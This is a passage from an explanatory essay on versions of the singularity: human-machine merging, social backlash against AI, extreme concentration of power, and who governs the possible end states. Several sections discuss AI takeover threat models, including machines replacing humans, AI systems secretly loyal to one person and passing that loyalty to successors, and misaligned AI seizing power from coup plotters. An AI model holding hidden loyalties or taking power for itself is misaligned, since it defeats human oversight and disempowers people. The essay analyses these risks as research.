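Transpolitica points out that progress on any of the four routes can speed up further progress on the same route. People with better interfaces can design better interfaces, and people with better brains can do better biotechnology. This is Good's loop, but it runs more slowly because it depends on changing people. A developer can copy an improved program onto thousands of machines in an afternoon, but a surgeon has to install an improved implant in one patient at a time. Progress on one route can also speed up another. For example, AI might design the implants.

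Kurzweil, the theorist of accelerating change, is also the best-known advocate of merging with machines. Kurzweil (2006) wrote that we will combine our brain and computer power to think and create in ways we can hardly imagine now. He has predicted that by 2029 an AI will be able to do everything a human can. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports his prediction that by 2045 people will multiply their effective intelligence "a billion fold" by merging with AI. After that they would be mainly technological, perhaps with some biological parts, and free of disease and ageing.

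The billionfold figure makes it unclear what merging means. If the capacities of brain and machine simply add up, the brain supplies a billionth of the total, and the combined mind would lose almost nothing without it. The result would still be a human achievement in an important sense if the small biological part set the goals for the rest, but a curve of growing computing power can't show that it would.

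In *Humans and Intelligent Machines* (2020), the British philosopher David Pearce distinguishes three scenarios and calls Kurzweil's "fusion". In this scenario, implants first join human minds to AI, and later people scan their brains and upload themselves into a more durable medium. In the end state, the distinction between biological and non-biological machines has effectively disappeared, and people can live indefinitely in digital form.

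Pearce's second scenario is replacement, which he attributes to Good and, more recently, to Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In this scenario, software improves itself so quickly that humans become irrelevant to the future of intelligence, and the machines probably don't share human interests. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis expects a more violent replacement, in which the machines win a "gigadeath" war later this century and then colonise the cosmos.

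The remaining scenario, a biological intelligence explosion, is Pearce's own, from *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012). People edit their own genes, starting with single genes and eventually changing hundreds, and use narrow AI (AI built for particular tasks) to find and correct faults. Each improvement makes them better at finding the next. Pearce expects this to produce biological people who have abolished ageing and disease, and who live with varying degrees of bliss instead of suffering.

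Pearce expects biological minds to survive mainly because he doubts digital computers can ever be conscious. He conjectures that a unified mind depends on quantum effects in the brain, and that a machine without experience could never understand experience, so it would lack full intelligence. He admits this is speculation and cites the physicist Max Tegmark, who argues that such quantum states break down far too quickly in a warm brain to be useful. Even if Pearce is right about consciousness, machines could still replace people, because a machine can outdo them at research, trade or war without feeling anything. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and whether they felt anything made no difference to the solution.

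Eden distinguishes two kinds of singularity. In an AI singularity, superintelligent machines emerge. In an IA ("intelligence amplification") singularity, people become superintelligent by merging their biology with technology. Pearce's replacement scenario is the first kind, and his other two are the second. Eden notes that writers usually describe the AI version as a grave threat and the IA version as an escape from disease, ageing and hunger, so two people arguing about whether the singularity would be a catastrophe may be thinking of different events. He thinks the two versions are in a race, and he uses Pearce's question "Will our successors be our descendants?" to sum up what is at stake.

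Eden's own account of the risks is a reason to doubt the optimism about the IA version. He argues that the wider the gap in intelligence, the more indifferent the superior beings may become, whether they are artificial or posthuman. They might destroy a city of ordinary humans as readily as we destroy an anthill to build a motorway. *A World of Views* (2014) suggests that a person a thousand times more intelligent than the brightest human so far would hardly be recognisable as human. Amplification may therefore be dangerous for people who do not receive it, even if it is wonderful for those who do.

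### Who gets enhanced

In the most attractive version, enhancement is available to everyone who wants it. The science-fiction writer David Brin describes a "positive singularity" in which normal people have every opportunity to improve themselves dramatically and nothing is compulsory, according to Transpolitica. These two conditions could conflict. If enhanced surgeons made far fewer mistakes, hospitals would soon stop hiring unenhanced ones, and a surgeon who exercised the right to refuse enhancement would lose the job. To keep the choice real, a society would have to reserve some work for people who declined enhancement, or support them in another way.

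Universal enhancement also leaves open who controls the equipment. The philosophers Sandy Boucher and John Kendall Hawkins warn that, once people and machines are inseparable, "we won't be able to live without them", as Futurism reported. If one company supplied the software in everybody's implants, its customers would be equal to one another but would all depend on the company. It could raise the price, withdraw a feature or change how the implants affected their thinking. A society with open standards and many suppliers would be much freer, even if its citizens had the same mental abilities.

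If enhancement goes to those who can pay, the outcome depends on whether the others catch up. Suppose each upgrade raises a person's earning power by 20 percent. If the rich stay two upgrades ahead, they earn 44 percent more than otherwise similar people, which is a large but familiar gap. If higher earnings let them buy each new upgrade sooner, their lead keeps growing, and at ten upgrades they earn about six times as much. The usual reply is that prices will fall, as they did for mobile phones, which is reasonable as long as early buyers cannot use their advantage to keep others out. The comparison is limited, though, because mobile phones never made their first owners much better at politics or business. Genetic enhancements could also pass to the buyers' children, which would make the "sinister elite" that worried Vinge's reviewer hereditary.

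A state could also choose whom to enhance, most likely soldiers, scientists or senior officials. The Conversation's *Futurists predict a point where humans and machines become one* says people should be concerned about what DARPA, the US military's research agency, funds. At first the enhanced group would depend on the state for surgery and maintenance, so the state could reward loyalty and withdraw the enhancement from dissenters. Later the officials in charge might be trying to control people who understood the situation better than they did, the same problem that developers of a superintelligent AI would face. The enhanced group could then end up ruling the state.

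### Can enhanced people keep up with AI?

Brain implants are still mainly a medical technology. In 2019 Edward Chang, a neurosurgeon at the University of California, San Francisco, placed a thin sheet of electrodes on the brain of a 36-year-old man nicknamed Pancho, who had lost the power of speech after a stroke. According to Nautilus, the electrodes pick up signals from the neurons that control the mouth and larynx, and a port on his head passes them to a computer. The implant restores a lost ability but doesn't make him more intelligent. An implant that reads attempts to speak can't deliver sentences faster than its wearer can think of them.

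Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, expanded its work in 2025 but was still restoring movement and speech to paralysed patients. Enhanced memory and direct access to information remained long-term aims, according to Metavert's *Transhumanism vs Singularity*. Hanley wrote in 2015 that doctors in rich countries could not justify implanting electrodes in a healthy person, but that once a patient had them for a medical reason, engineers could design further interfaces for memory or calculation. If he is right, the first enhanced people will be disabled patients rather than the rich.

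Metavert also counts skilled use of AI as cognitive enhancement, since it already gives some people an advantage without surgery or gene editing. On that definition, many people are enhanced today. One test of the claim is whether the ability remains when the tool is removed. A mathematician who loses access to an AI system keeps the proofs it helped produce but loses much of the ability to produce more. An implant connected to a remote server would fail the same test, because in both cases the supplier controls access to the ability.

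Kennedy (2014), in *Brain-machine interfaces as a challenge to the “moment of singularity”*, hoped that implants would keep machines from ever overtaking people. He argued that human brains with unlimited memory, calculation and communication would have a competitive edge over AI. But the AI parts of such a hybrid could also run without the brain, so the hybrid stays ahead only if the brain adds enough to make up for its slowness. Jaffe and Sherburn's human experts were already loose hybrids, since they had an AI coding agent, yet Claude Opus 5.5 still chose experiments more efficiently. A direct connection to the brain would have saved the experts some typing, but would not by itself have improved their judgement.

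*We Are the Borg*, in The American Scholar, also objects that brains and AI systems process information so differently that connecting them might produce "an incoherent jumble". Kurzweil admits that scientists have only a vague idea of how human thought works, but he expects them to solve the problem by the late 2030s. Pancho's implant shows that engineers can read some signals without a full theory of the mind, but adding new knowledge or better reasoning to a brain is much harder than decoding attempted speech.

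The biological route is slower still if it involves editing embryos, because the children take about twenty years to grow up. Even at the older rate in Jaffe and Sherburn's data, one doubling every 14 months, AI would double its efficiency at choosing experiments about 17 times in that period. Changing adults' brains would avoid the wait, if anyone learned how to do it. Pearce's *The Biointelligence Explosion* opens by contrasting slow genetic evolution with fast progress in AI. Pearce later conceded that, if an intelligence explosion is as close as some people claim, a radical biological change in human well-being is unlikely to come in time. AI is therefore far ahead in Eden's race. Large-scale human enhancement is more likely to come afterwards, with AI doing much of the research, and whoever controls that AI would have a large say in who gets enhanced.

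### Society breaks first

Petr Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026) proposes a version that needs neither superhuman machines nor enhanced people. Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences' Institute of Philosophy, defines a social singularity as "a social discontinuity generated by the anticipated or imagined approach of technological singularity". Society behaves as if the threshold were already here or could not be prevented. He adds that the response has to be strong enough to redirect the development, deployment or governance of AI, and that backlash, protest and slow regulation are not enough.

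He developed the idea as a criticism of gradual scenarios. In some, known as gradual disempowerment, humans slowly lose influence as institutions come to need people less. In others, harms from AI build up until society collapses. Jedlička examines one example of each and objects that people in them hardly fight back. Every feedback loop in the two scenarios makes the danger worse, and none sets off resistance that slows it down. A model by Ishizaki and Sugiyama, in which AI improves itself until it reaches a singularity, explicitly assumes "no external disruptions" apart from limited resources. Jedlička thinks this kind of simplification makes the forecasts unlikely, because it leaves out conflict, one of the main ways societies have dealt with new technology.

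His first mechanism is self-fulfilling belief. If enough customers believe that a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. People also respond to what they think AI will do to them, which may differ from what it is doing. A worker who blames AI for a layoff may join a campaign against it even if the real cause was a bad business decision. A prediction of the singularity can also make itself false by frightening people into stopping the work that would have led to the singularity.

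Beliefs change history when people organise around them. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", made up of AI entrepreneurs and people whose jobs depend on the industry, opposed by people who have lost work or autonomy. He sees early signs of this opposition in hunger strikes, attempts to poison AI training data, and the American screenwriters' strike of 2023, which demanded rules on the use of AI. The best-known precedent he cites is the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812. Today's threatened workers are often highly skilled professionals and may be better at organising than the Luddites were.

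Countries then diverge because their institutions differ. Early choices, such as whether to release a model's weights openly, can be hard to reverse. The European Union's stronger regulation and social protection may reduce the harm from lost jobs, while the Chinese Communist Party can control both how AI is deployed and how the public discusses it. The United States relies more on voluntary measures. A break could therefore happen in one region and not in others, which would make it much harder for public resistance to halt AI, because rivals may carry on if one country stops.

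The last mechanism is psychological. In a 2026 study by Nozawa and colleagues, which Jedlička describes, children formed strong bonds with warm, touchable robots within days, even though the robots could not speak, and turned to them for security when separated from their mothers. People attached to AI companions may later defend them politically. But people also resist when they feel someone is taking away their freedom, a response psychologists call reactance. A system that watches and instructs them could easily provoke it, so the same product might create both supporters and opponents within one family.

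Jedlička says that the timing of such a break is hard to predict, and one theory he cites explains why. In the sociologist Mark Granovetter's threshold model, each person joins a riot once a certain number of others have joined. If a crowd of 100 has one person who will start alone, another who will join after one, another after two, and so on up to 99, everyone ends up rioting. If the second person waits for two others instead of one, the riot stops after a single person. The two crowds would look almost identical in a survey, so public opinion of AI could seem stable until shortly before an upheaval.

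He describes two main possible outcomes. Either the social singularity curtails AI and prevents the technological one, or people ignore the warnings and the technological singularity follows anyway. The second could be worse than if nobody had protested, because a failed revolt can strengthen those in power and delay change for decades.

His criticism of the gradual scenarios is fair. His precedents show that people resist disruptive machines, but they are much weaker evidence that resistance changes the technology. By his own account, the direct effects of the machine-breakers were often short-lived. Opponents of AI may also lose leverage over time, since a strike is powerful only while employers need the strikers. Resistance therefore has the best chance of redirecting AI early on, before AI has taken over much of the work, but at that stage the case for resistance rests mostly on forecasts.

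### How anyone could tell

Identifying a social singularity requires evidence that the way people develop, use or govern AI changed abruptly, and that expectation caused the change. Evidence of the cause is harder to find. Insights' *The Singularity Has Arrived* suggested in August 2026 that society may already have crossed a "cultural singularity", because governments are rewriting laws and universities are redesigning their assessments. But universities are mostly responding to tools their students already use, which is not what Jedlička means by a social singularity.

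A clearer case would be an agreement among the leading AI countries to stop training more powerful models before any disaster had happened. Progress would slow even though the money, chips and ideas to continue were still available. Another sign would be fierce resistance in occupations that AI had barely touched. If protests followed forecasts more closely than job losses, people would probably be reacting to what they expected AI to do.

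Biologists set a small precedent in the 1970s, when they held off certain experiments with recombinant DNA because they feared creating deadly pathogens. Eden reports that everyone observed this moratorium. The Asilomar conference then set safety guidelines that allowed research to continue. Scientists redirected a technology because of what they expected, but society as a whole hardly changed, so this falls well short of a social singularity.

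The events of 2026 also fall short of Jedlička's definition, which requires a change of course. Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?* reported that in the autumn Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, announced his resignation in a viral post accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Like Dario Amodei's request for slower progress, this was only a warning. Expectations of the singularity also encourage companies to invest and to race one another, and Jedlička accepts that anticipation can accelerate AI as well as restrain it. So far, though, the racing has pushed development further in the direction it was already going.

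## Concentration of power as a singularity

A political version of the singularity, in which a very small group gains permanent control of advanced technology, can be called a power-concentration singularity. Strikers lose their leverage once machines can do their work, and soldiers and officials could lose theirs in the same way. Whoever commanded the machines might then keep power regardless of what everyone else wanted. Anyone applying the term has to specify how few people hold control, what they control, and how hard it would be to take it from them.

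### How few, over what, and how firmly

*Extreme power concentration*, an article by Rose Hadshar for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes an extreme case in which only a handful of people make all the important decisions about the future. Nothing like that exists today, although the three richest men have about $1 trillion between them and almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. No country produces more than a quarter of world output, and Walmart, the company with the largest revenue, takes in only about 0.6 percent of that total.

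The number of rulers can be a misleading measure of how concentrated power is. A general who rules through a million soldiers shares power with them, because they can refuse orders, but would hold all of it if obedient drones replaced them.

The philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes two kinds of power in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024). Power over people is the ability to get them to do things they would not otherwise do. Power to achieve things is the capacity to act, for example to build a factory or cure a disease. A researcher who cures cancer gains wealth and therefore the power to do more, but the patients gain as well. Power over others necessarily disempowers them when it is illegitimate. A basketball coach's power need not disempower the players, because they have agreed to it and benefit from it.

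A company whose AI is far better than anyone else's has gained power to achieve things, but nobody has necessarily lost anything yet. Bales explains that others might lose later, because acquiring the power may use up something scarce, such as land or energy, and the holder may use it to control other people or change the world they live in. He is writing about AI systems that seize power for themselves, but the same reasoning applies to people who own AI.

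Bales distinguishes three ways to lose power. In domination, someone holds illegitimate power over you. In incapacitation, you can no longer build a flourishing life. In disenfranchisement, humans lose their influence over how civilisation develops. People under a generous oligarchy could have excellent food, housing and health care and still have no say in how civilisation develops. Bales's definition of disenfranchisement doesn't cover this case, because he counts even the whims of a single human dictator as human influence. To describe concentration of power, one has to ask how much influence most people have.

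Control can be more or less firm. Voters can remove some oligarchies at the next election, while only a general strike or a coup would bring down others. Lock-in is complete when none of these would work. Bales draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit's view that domination requires only the ability to control others, whether or not anyone uses it. If that is right, the harm begins when the owners can no longer be removed, even if they treat everyone well for years afterwards.

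### Dependence on owners and dependence on machines

In *The Oligarch Control Problem*, a December 2025 post on his blog, dw2, the futurist David Wood describes two singularities at which people lose power. At the economic singularity, AI does almost all jobs better than people can. Most people then have no economic value and are at the mercy of the oligarchs who own the AI. At the technological singularity, superintelligent machines make all the key decisions about the future, and everyone, including the oligarchs, is at the mercy of the machines. The British writer Calum Chace had already used the first term in the title of his 2016 book *The Economic Singularity*.

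Wood thinks the two dangers have the same structure. Even oligarchs who aren't bad people have reason to fear each other, especially if the next advance in AI might give one of them a brief unique advantage, so each will put their own security ahead of sharing the wealth. The same reasoning applies to the machines, even if they aren't hostile. Wood therefore doesn't trust moral appeals or rivalry at the top to protect everyone else. He wants society to act well before either singularity, while it still has leverage.

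People can lose their economic value without losing political power. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments court them because they vote. An economic singularity would concentrate political power only if votes also stopped influencing government decisions. A singularity in which an oligarch rules may also be hard to distinguish in practice from one in which AI rules, since the oligarch's power over other people depends on controlling the AI. If the AI stopped obeying, the first would become the second.

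### When a lead becomes permanent

Owners are much harder to displace if nobody can catch up with them. A simple calculation with the growth equation shows when that might happen. Two actors, which could be companies or countries, start at 1.1 and 1. They are completely isolated from each other, and each grows according to

x' = x^φ

If φ is 1, both grow exponentially and the leader stays 10 percent ahead forever. If φ is 1/2, a starting value of x0 grows to (√x0 + t/2)² at time t, and the ratio of the leader's value to the other's tends to 1. By t = 10 the leader is only 1.6 percent ahead, although the absolute gap keeps growing.

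If φ is 2, the solution is x0/(1 − x0·t), and the lead grows very quickly.

| Time | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 9.2 | 5 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 110 | 10 | 11 |
| 0.909 | infinite | 11 | infinite |

The leader's value becomes infinite at t = 1/1.1, or about 0.909, when the follower's value is only 11. For most of the time before that, the two competitors would have looked fairly similar.

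Because both actors are on the same curve, the follower reaches every level the leader has reached, after a fixed delay. The delay is roughly a tenth of a unit of time for all three values of φ, but how much the leader gains during it depends on φ. With φ = 2, the follower's level also becomes infinite, at t = 1. In this calculation, the leader therefore has an overwhelming advantage for a short period, and keeps it permanently only by using that period to stop the follower or to take something that cannot be shared.

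A country might concentrate power by claiming space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, according to Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), so a country that controlled the solar system would dominate economically. But a lead on Earth might not be enough to claim most of it. Followers could wait and build faster probes, and nobody knows how easy it would be to defend the first claims.

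A lead can widen without limit even if growth stays finite at every date. Under Sandberg's borderline equation x' = (1 + log x)·x, which produces such growth, the same two actors differ by a factor of 6.8 at t = 3 and by a factor of about 1.4 million at t = 5. This matters because infinite growth is harder to get than the simple equation implies. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord showed that growth cannot approach a vertical asymptote unless the time needed for each round of self-improvement shrinks rapidly towards zero. Large improvements are not enough if every round takes, say, three months. Ord still expects self-improvement to widen the gap between a leading AI system and a rival a few months behind, and so to make a winner-takes-all outcome more likely.

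### Copying, trade, theft and resistance

The calculation rules out copying, trade, theft and resistance. Real competitors do all of these, and each changes the result.

Copying is much easier than discovery. In a 1998 mailing-list discussion (*Re: Singularity or Holocaust?*, Hanson, 1998), Sandberg suggested modelling copying as diffusion, with each actor growing exponentially and also gaining from the others. In his equations, the ratio between any two actors tends to 1. The absolute difference can still grow if diffusion is slow enough, and Sandberg doubted that equalising forces would keep it finite.

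If φ is 2, copying at a fixed rate keeps the follower close for a while, but the leader eventually pulls ahead. For example, if the two start again from 1.1 and 1, and copying alone would halve the gap every 0.07 units of time, the follower is about 1 percent behind when the leader reaches 1,000 but only about half the leader's size when the leader reaches 100,000. The result depends on whether growth reaches another limit first and whether copying also gets faster as AI improves.

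Forethought thinks the best objection to the idea that one country could outgrow all the others is that the others could copy its technology. Japan and China grew quickly in the twentieth century by adopting existing technologies, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 copied and improved on American training methods. AI would also be most valuable in combination with workers and factories, most of which are outside any one country. If American AI systems taught a German factory to build advanced robots, the robots and much of the know-how would be in Germany. The leading country could forbid its companies to sell such services abroad, but it would lose income, and the companies would fight the ban.

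If every country had the same technology and growth was faster than exponential, a country or bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world on its own. Otherwise, the other countries could trade with one another and outgrow it. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, but together with its allies it already produces more than half. Forethought thinks a leader in AI could plausibly pass half by itself, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. Cutting off trade would still be expensive at first, because no country can make advanced chips by itself.

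Theft can wipe out a lead all at once. With φ = 2, a follower that stole everything the leader had at t = 0.8 would jump from 5 to 9.2, and the two would be equal from then on. However, theft may become harder as AI replaces researchers. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, argued that leaks and spying would decline sharply once no human held the important secrets. The commenter thought even a small nation could then outgrow the world if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months.

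The commenter made an exception for a physical attack or a very strong trade embargo, so the claim depends on the rest of the world not resisting. Forethought also leaves military intervention out of its analysis. Rivals who understood the calculation would have strong reason to intervene early, when the leader was only slightly ahead, but they could not be sure then that the lead would grow.

Resistance could also come from inside the winning coalition. If 100 people held equal shares of the economy, 51 of them could form a trading bloc and leave the other 49 behind, but then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. A shared ideology or a strong government could hold the bloc together, so a single well-organised state poses a greater danger than a loose alliance.

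Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to keep its technology from spreading. The United States is not currently coordinated enough to do this, but a small group that had seized the government and was running it with obedient AI might be.

### Seizing power with AI

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how such a group might take over. Rulers have always needed other people's cooperation. A coup needs soldiers, and a dictatorship also needs police and officials, any of whom can refuse an order, carry it out slowly or warn the public. If AI systems did this work, the plotters would no longer need those people's cooperation.

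Even now, a small group can sometimes seize power. According to 80,000 Hours, 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. They succeeded because nobody organised the rest of the army against them. But successful coups almost never happen in mature democracies, where far more people would have to stand aside. AI could remove that protection if the armed forces relied heavily on autonomous systems built to obey a particular official instead of the law.

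An AI system might also be secretly loyal to one person while doing its ordinary work well. If AI systems helped build their successors, they could pass this loyalty on, and it might eventually reach systems that the government or the army used. Researchers have already trained models with hidden objectives, though so far these have been basic and easy to detect.

Exclusive access to the best AI would make it easier to concentrate power. Companies already use some models internally before releasing them, or without ever releasing them. A few executives or officials might have planning or hacking abilities that nobody else could match. Outsiders with weaker AI would also struggle to find a hidden loyalty in a stronger system. However, a company might have good reasons to restrict a dangerous model, so secrecy alone is poor evidence of a plot.

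80,000 Hours acknowledges that taking over one government falls far short of making all the important decisions in the world. Its fuller account of extreme power concentration adds two other forces. A company or country might become so rich that governments could no longer constrain it, and most people might lose the ability to understand what was happening and organise against it. These forces would reinforce each other and make a seizure of power easier. Hadshar also co-wrote *AI-enabled coups*, so the two works are not independent support for the same conclusion.

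In the article's fictional example, a company called Apex AI gains power without a coup. It automates its research in 2029 and wins three of the nine seats on a government council that oversees American AI. By 2035, its systems draft most of the council's proposals, evaluate the options and filter what the other members read. The executives could seize control openly but don't need to, because every major decision already goes their way.

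80,000 Hours raises several objections to its own case. Self-improvement might be too weak to give one developer a lasting lead. The measurements from 2026 weaken this objection, since AI has clearly made AI research faster, but they do not show that one company can stay ahead. Competition might also give everyone equally good models. Finally, most people in power would lose out if one small group took over, so they have a strong motive to prevent it if they notice in time. Noticing in time would be hard in the Apex example, because the other council members see mainly what Apex's systems show them.

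Another objection is that plotters who used AI to seize power might lose it to the AI. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that they would have to trust the AI and could not easily use other people to control it. A misaligned system, meaning one that does not reliably pursue the goals its developers intended, could then take power for itself. This risk should deter careful plotters, but everyone else would lose power whether the plotters or the AI ended up with it.

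### Losing influence without a plot

Most people could lose their influence without anyone trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that the economy, culture and the state serve human interests because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human work and thought to function. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always been true. If AI took over the work, the second reason would disappear and the first would weaken.

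The economy shows the process most clearly. About 60 percent of American output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of output. Companies mostly produce what people want because people have money, and most people have money because they work. A company that insisted on human workers and human decisions would lose customers to competitors that used AI, so even managers who disliked the change would have to accept it or go out of business. Wages might be a poor warning, because in a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues they rise at first and collapse shortly before automation is complete.

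Cultural ideas have so far needed people to hold and spread them. An ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them, which set a rough limit on how harmful it could be. AI systems could keep such an ideology going without human followers. They could also create and test persuasive messages much faster than people learn to resist them. In a milder possibility, human culture flourishes but gradually loses influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which produce remarkable work yet remain marginal within modern states.

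States depend on their people for taxes, soldiers and officials, which gives even autocrats a reason to keep the public reasonably content. States that get most of their revenue from oil depend on their people less and tend to be less responsive to them. A government that got most of its revenue from taxes on AI companies and used AI for policing would be in a similar position, and could also stop protests before they grew. Elections might continue while the AI systems that drafted and carried out the laws made most of the real choices.

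Kulveit and colleagues argue that if the economy went wrong, state intervention could shift the problem without solving it. If the government taxed AI profits and gave everyone an income, people would depend on the state for their living when it no longer depended on them.

They distinguish two end points. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford basic necessities such as food and energy because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and other resources.

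Jedlička objects that this account is too close to technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own logic and society has to adapt. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who compares a new technology to an open door that people may decide not to go through. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that those who refuse will lose out to those who don't. This is convincing for a single company, or a country with strong rivals, but less so where a law can bind all competitors at once, as safety rules do in many industries. However, companies would spend some of their AI profits lobbying against such a law.

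Gradual disempowerment might leave a small group in charge or, as 80,000 Hours points out, it might pass power to AI systems and leave humans with none. The first outcome requires that a few people, most likely the systems' owners, still direct the systems after everyone else has lost influence.

### Would the owners stay in control?

"Capital, AGI, and Human Ambition", an essay on the blog No Set Gauge, predicts that differences in wealth would become permanent after a singularity. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises the argument and then disputes it. According to the argument, AI would do all the work, including starting companies, so nobody could become rich through talent or effort. Everyone would have equally good AI investment advice and earn the same rate of return. A person with a thousand times as much capital as a neighbour would then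 stay a thousand times richer for ever, which is the φ = 1 case of the two-actor calculation. In the best version, society would resemble "a more unequal, unprecedentedly static, and much richer Norway", with AI in place of oil.

Others doubt that ownership would be enough to keep power, and compare today's owners with the landed aristocracy. Before the industrial revolution, aristocrats in most societies owned nearly all the capital, mainly farmland, and controlled politics. Although they seemed ideally placed to profit from an economy that needed huge investments in factories and railways, they lost most of their relative power within a century or two, in many countries without a violent revolution.

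Landowners' wealth was in land, while most of the growth was in new businesses. They could not buy a share of every promising factory, because many did not yet exist. They also had trouble charging industrialists the full value of a site, because they understood farming and knew less than the industrialists about factories. The owners of today's companies and houses might likewise miss the most profitable parts of an AI economy. Even if they bought shares, managers who understood the business could make most of the decisions, and an AI manager would have an even greater advantage over its shareholders.

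Small losses of share would add up quickly in a fast-growing economy. Suppose each time the economy doubles, the original owners lose 10 percent of their share of it to newcomers. Their share halves after about seven doublings. That takes about two centuries if the economy doubles every 30 years, as many economies have in recent history, but only seven months if it doubles every month. The owners would still get much richer in absolute terms.

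The comparison with the aristocracy is weaker if AI systems remain property and obey their owners. The newcomers who displaced the landowners had their own ambitions and could keep what they earned. Obedient AI systems would not compete with their owners in this way, and the owners would not need to understand the new industries because the AI would do so for them. The comparison is much stronger if AI systems can act independently and build up their own wealth, but then the original owners lose power to machines and most other people are no better off.

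Astral Codex Ten lists several other reasons to doubt that inequality would be permanent. Rich people might divide their fortunes among many children, or early savers might overtake them in importance. If the government paid everyone $50,000 a year and investments grew a thousandfold in the first year, someone who invested half of the first payment would have $25 million, while a neighbour who spent it all would have only the next payment. After a thousand years, the main division might be between people who were alive at the singularity and people born later.

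The most practical reason is that governments could tax wealth until its return fell below the economy's growth rate, so that large fortunes shrank relative to the economy. Astral Codex Ten calls this fairly likely, because voters who tolerate billionaires today might be less patient with immortal ones who do no work. But the tax requires a government that still answers to its voters, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments might not. The dispute over capital is therefore partly about whether democracy would survive the change, because voters in a working democracy could correct even extreme inequality.

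### What separates this from ordinary inequality

A concentration of power would count as a singularity if it ended rulers' dependence on the people they rule, which is one of the oldest patterns in politics. Extreme inequality has often existed without ending that dependence. Roman emperors, for example, needed farmers, soldiers and tax collectors, and that need gave other people some power over them. Some emperors were overthrown when their own guards turned against them.

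80,000 Hours describes several ways AI could make a dictatorship permanent. AI systems could make strikes and uprisings ineffective, and they could keep enforcing a dictator's wishes indefinitely after the dictator's death, whereas human successors often change course. If one power controlled the whole world, no foreign rival could overthrow it either. Bostrom calls a world order with a single highest decision-making agency a singleton.

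This is a better test than the distribution of income. Suppose everyone in a country has the same comfortable income, but six people control the machines that produce it and nobody can remove them. That country is past the threshold despite its equal incomes. A country with enormous fortunes and a powerful labour movement is not past it.

The test also separates a power-concentration singularity from Vinge's kind, which he expected to make the future impossible to predict. After a complete lock-in, politics might become easier to predict than ever, because the same people or instructions would decide everything from then on. The break with the past would be that large changes of government stopped happening.

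It would be hard to tell when a society had crossed the line, because a feedback loop can be well under way while the leader's advantage still looks ordinary, as it did for most of the two-actor calculation. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of economic output and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. These figures would measure how much people had delegated, but not whether they could take it back. A government could test that by trying to replace its AI supplier before it needed to.

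## End states sorted by who governs

Permanent control by a very small group is one possible end state, and writers on the singularity have listed many others since the 1990s. Most of these writers asked whether humanity would survive or whether people would be happy. To compare their lists politically, we can ask who makes the final decisions in each end state and whether the people they govern can change that.

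A decision is final if nobody else can overrule it. A central bank may set interest rates without consulting anyone, but if parliament can rewrite the bank's mandate, parliament has the final say. One person, a few people, many people or an AI system could have the final say over the future. It could also be that nobody has it, because no people survive or because competition pushes everyone in a direction that no one controls.

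### Brin's four outcomes

One of the earliest lists came out of a debate about Vinge's 1993 essay. In 1998 Robin Hanson collected comments on the essay from about a dozen writers, along with Vinge's replies. David Brin, the novelist who described the "positive singularity", saw three possibilities: people might achieve some form of singularity, or at least a shift to a more knowledgeable society; they might destroy themselves; or they might retreat into a traditional society that discouraged the kind of exploration that could lead to either result.

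Vinge replied that a singularity, as he understood it, did not rule out side effects such as the destruction of humanity. He also thought it quite plausible that humanity would destroy itself by other means, and suspected that the 1990s were only a short pause before weapons of mass destruction became widely available.

Brin's later essay "Singularities and Nightmares", which he recommends to readers in *David Brin's speculations about the future*, divides the singularity in two, which gives four outcomes:

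- Self-destruction, for example through war or environmental damage.
- A positive singularity, with progress open to everyone.
- A negative singularity, in which progress takes off but people today would hate the result, for example because superhuman machines abuse humans or leave them behind.
- Retreat to an older form of society that suppresses dangerous technology.

These outcomes describe how a future would look to people today, but not much about who would run it. For that, we can use a contrast Brin drew in a talk published as the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies' *CReST Bold Ideas Seminar* (2013). For about 6,000 years, he said, most societies were shaped like pyramids, with a few kings, priests and oligarchs above a mass of poor people. Diamond-shaped societies, where the middle class outnumbers both the rich and the poor and can outvote them, have appeared only in the last two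 centuries.

Retreat, in which people choose to give up advanced technology, might also bring back the old kind of rulers. Brin argued that pyramidal societies cared more about protecting their elites' privileges than about research, which could upset the existing order. This makes them best suited to holding technology back. The positive singularity would preserve the diamond-shaped society, while in the negative one machines dominate. Brin thought only a few versions of a technological singularity would leave normal-looking humans in charge.

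He also worried that elites might use enhancement to become as superior as they had always believed they were. None of his four outcomes quite fits this case, because technology has taken off and humans are in charge, but society is hierarchical again. Calling it a negative singularity would put rule by oligarchs under the same name as rule by machines, though the two would need different remedies.

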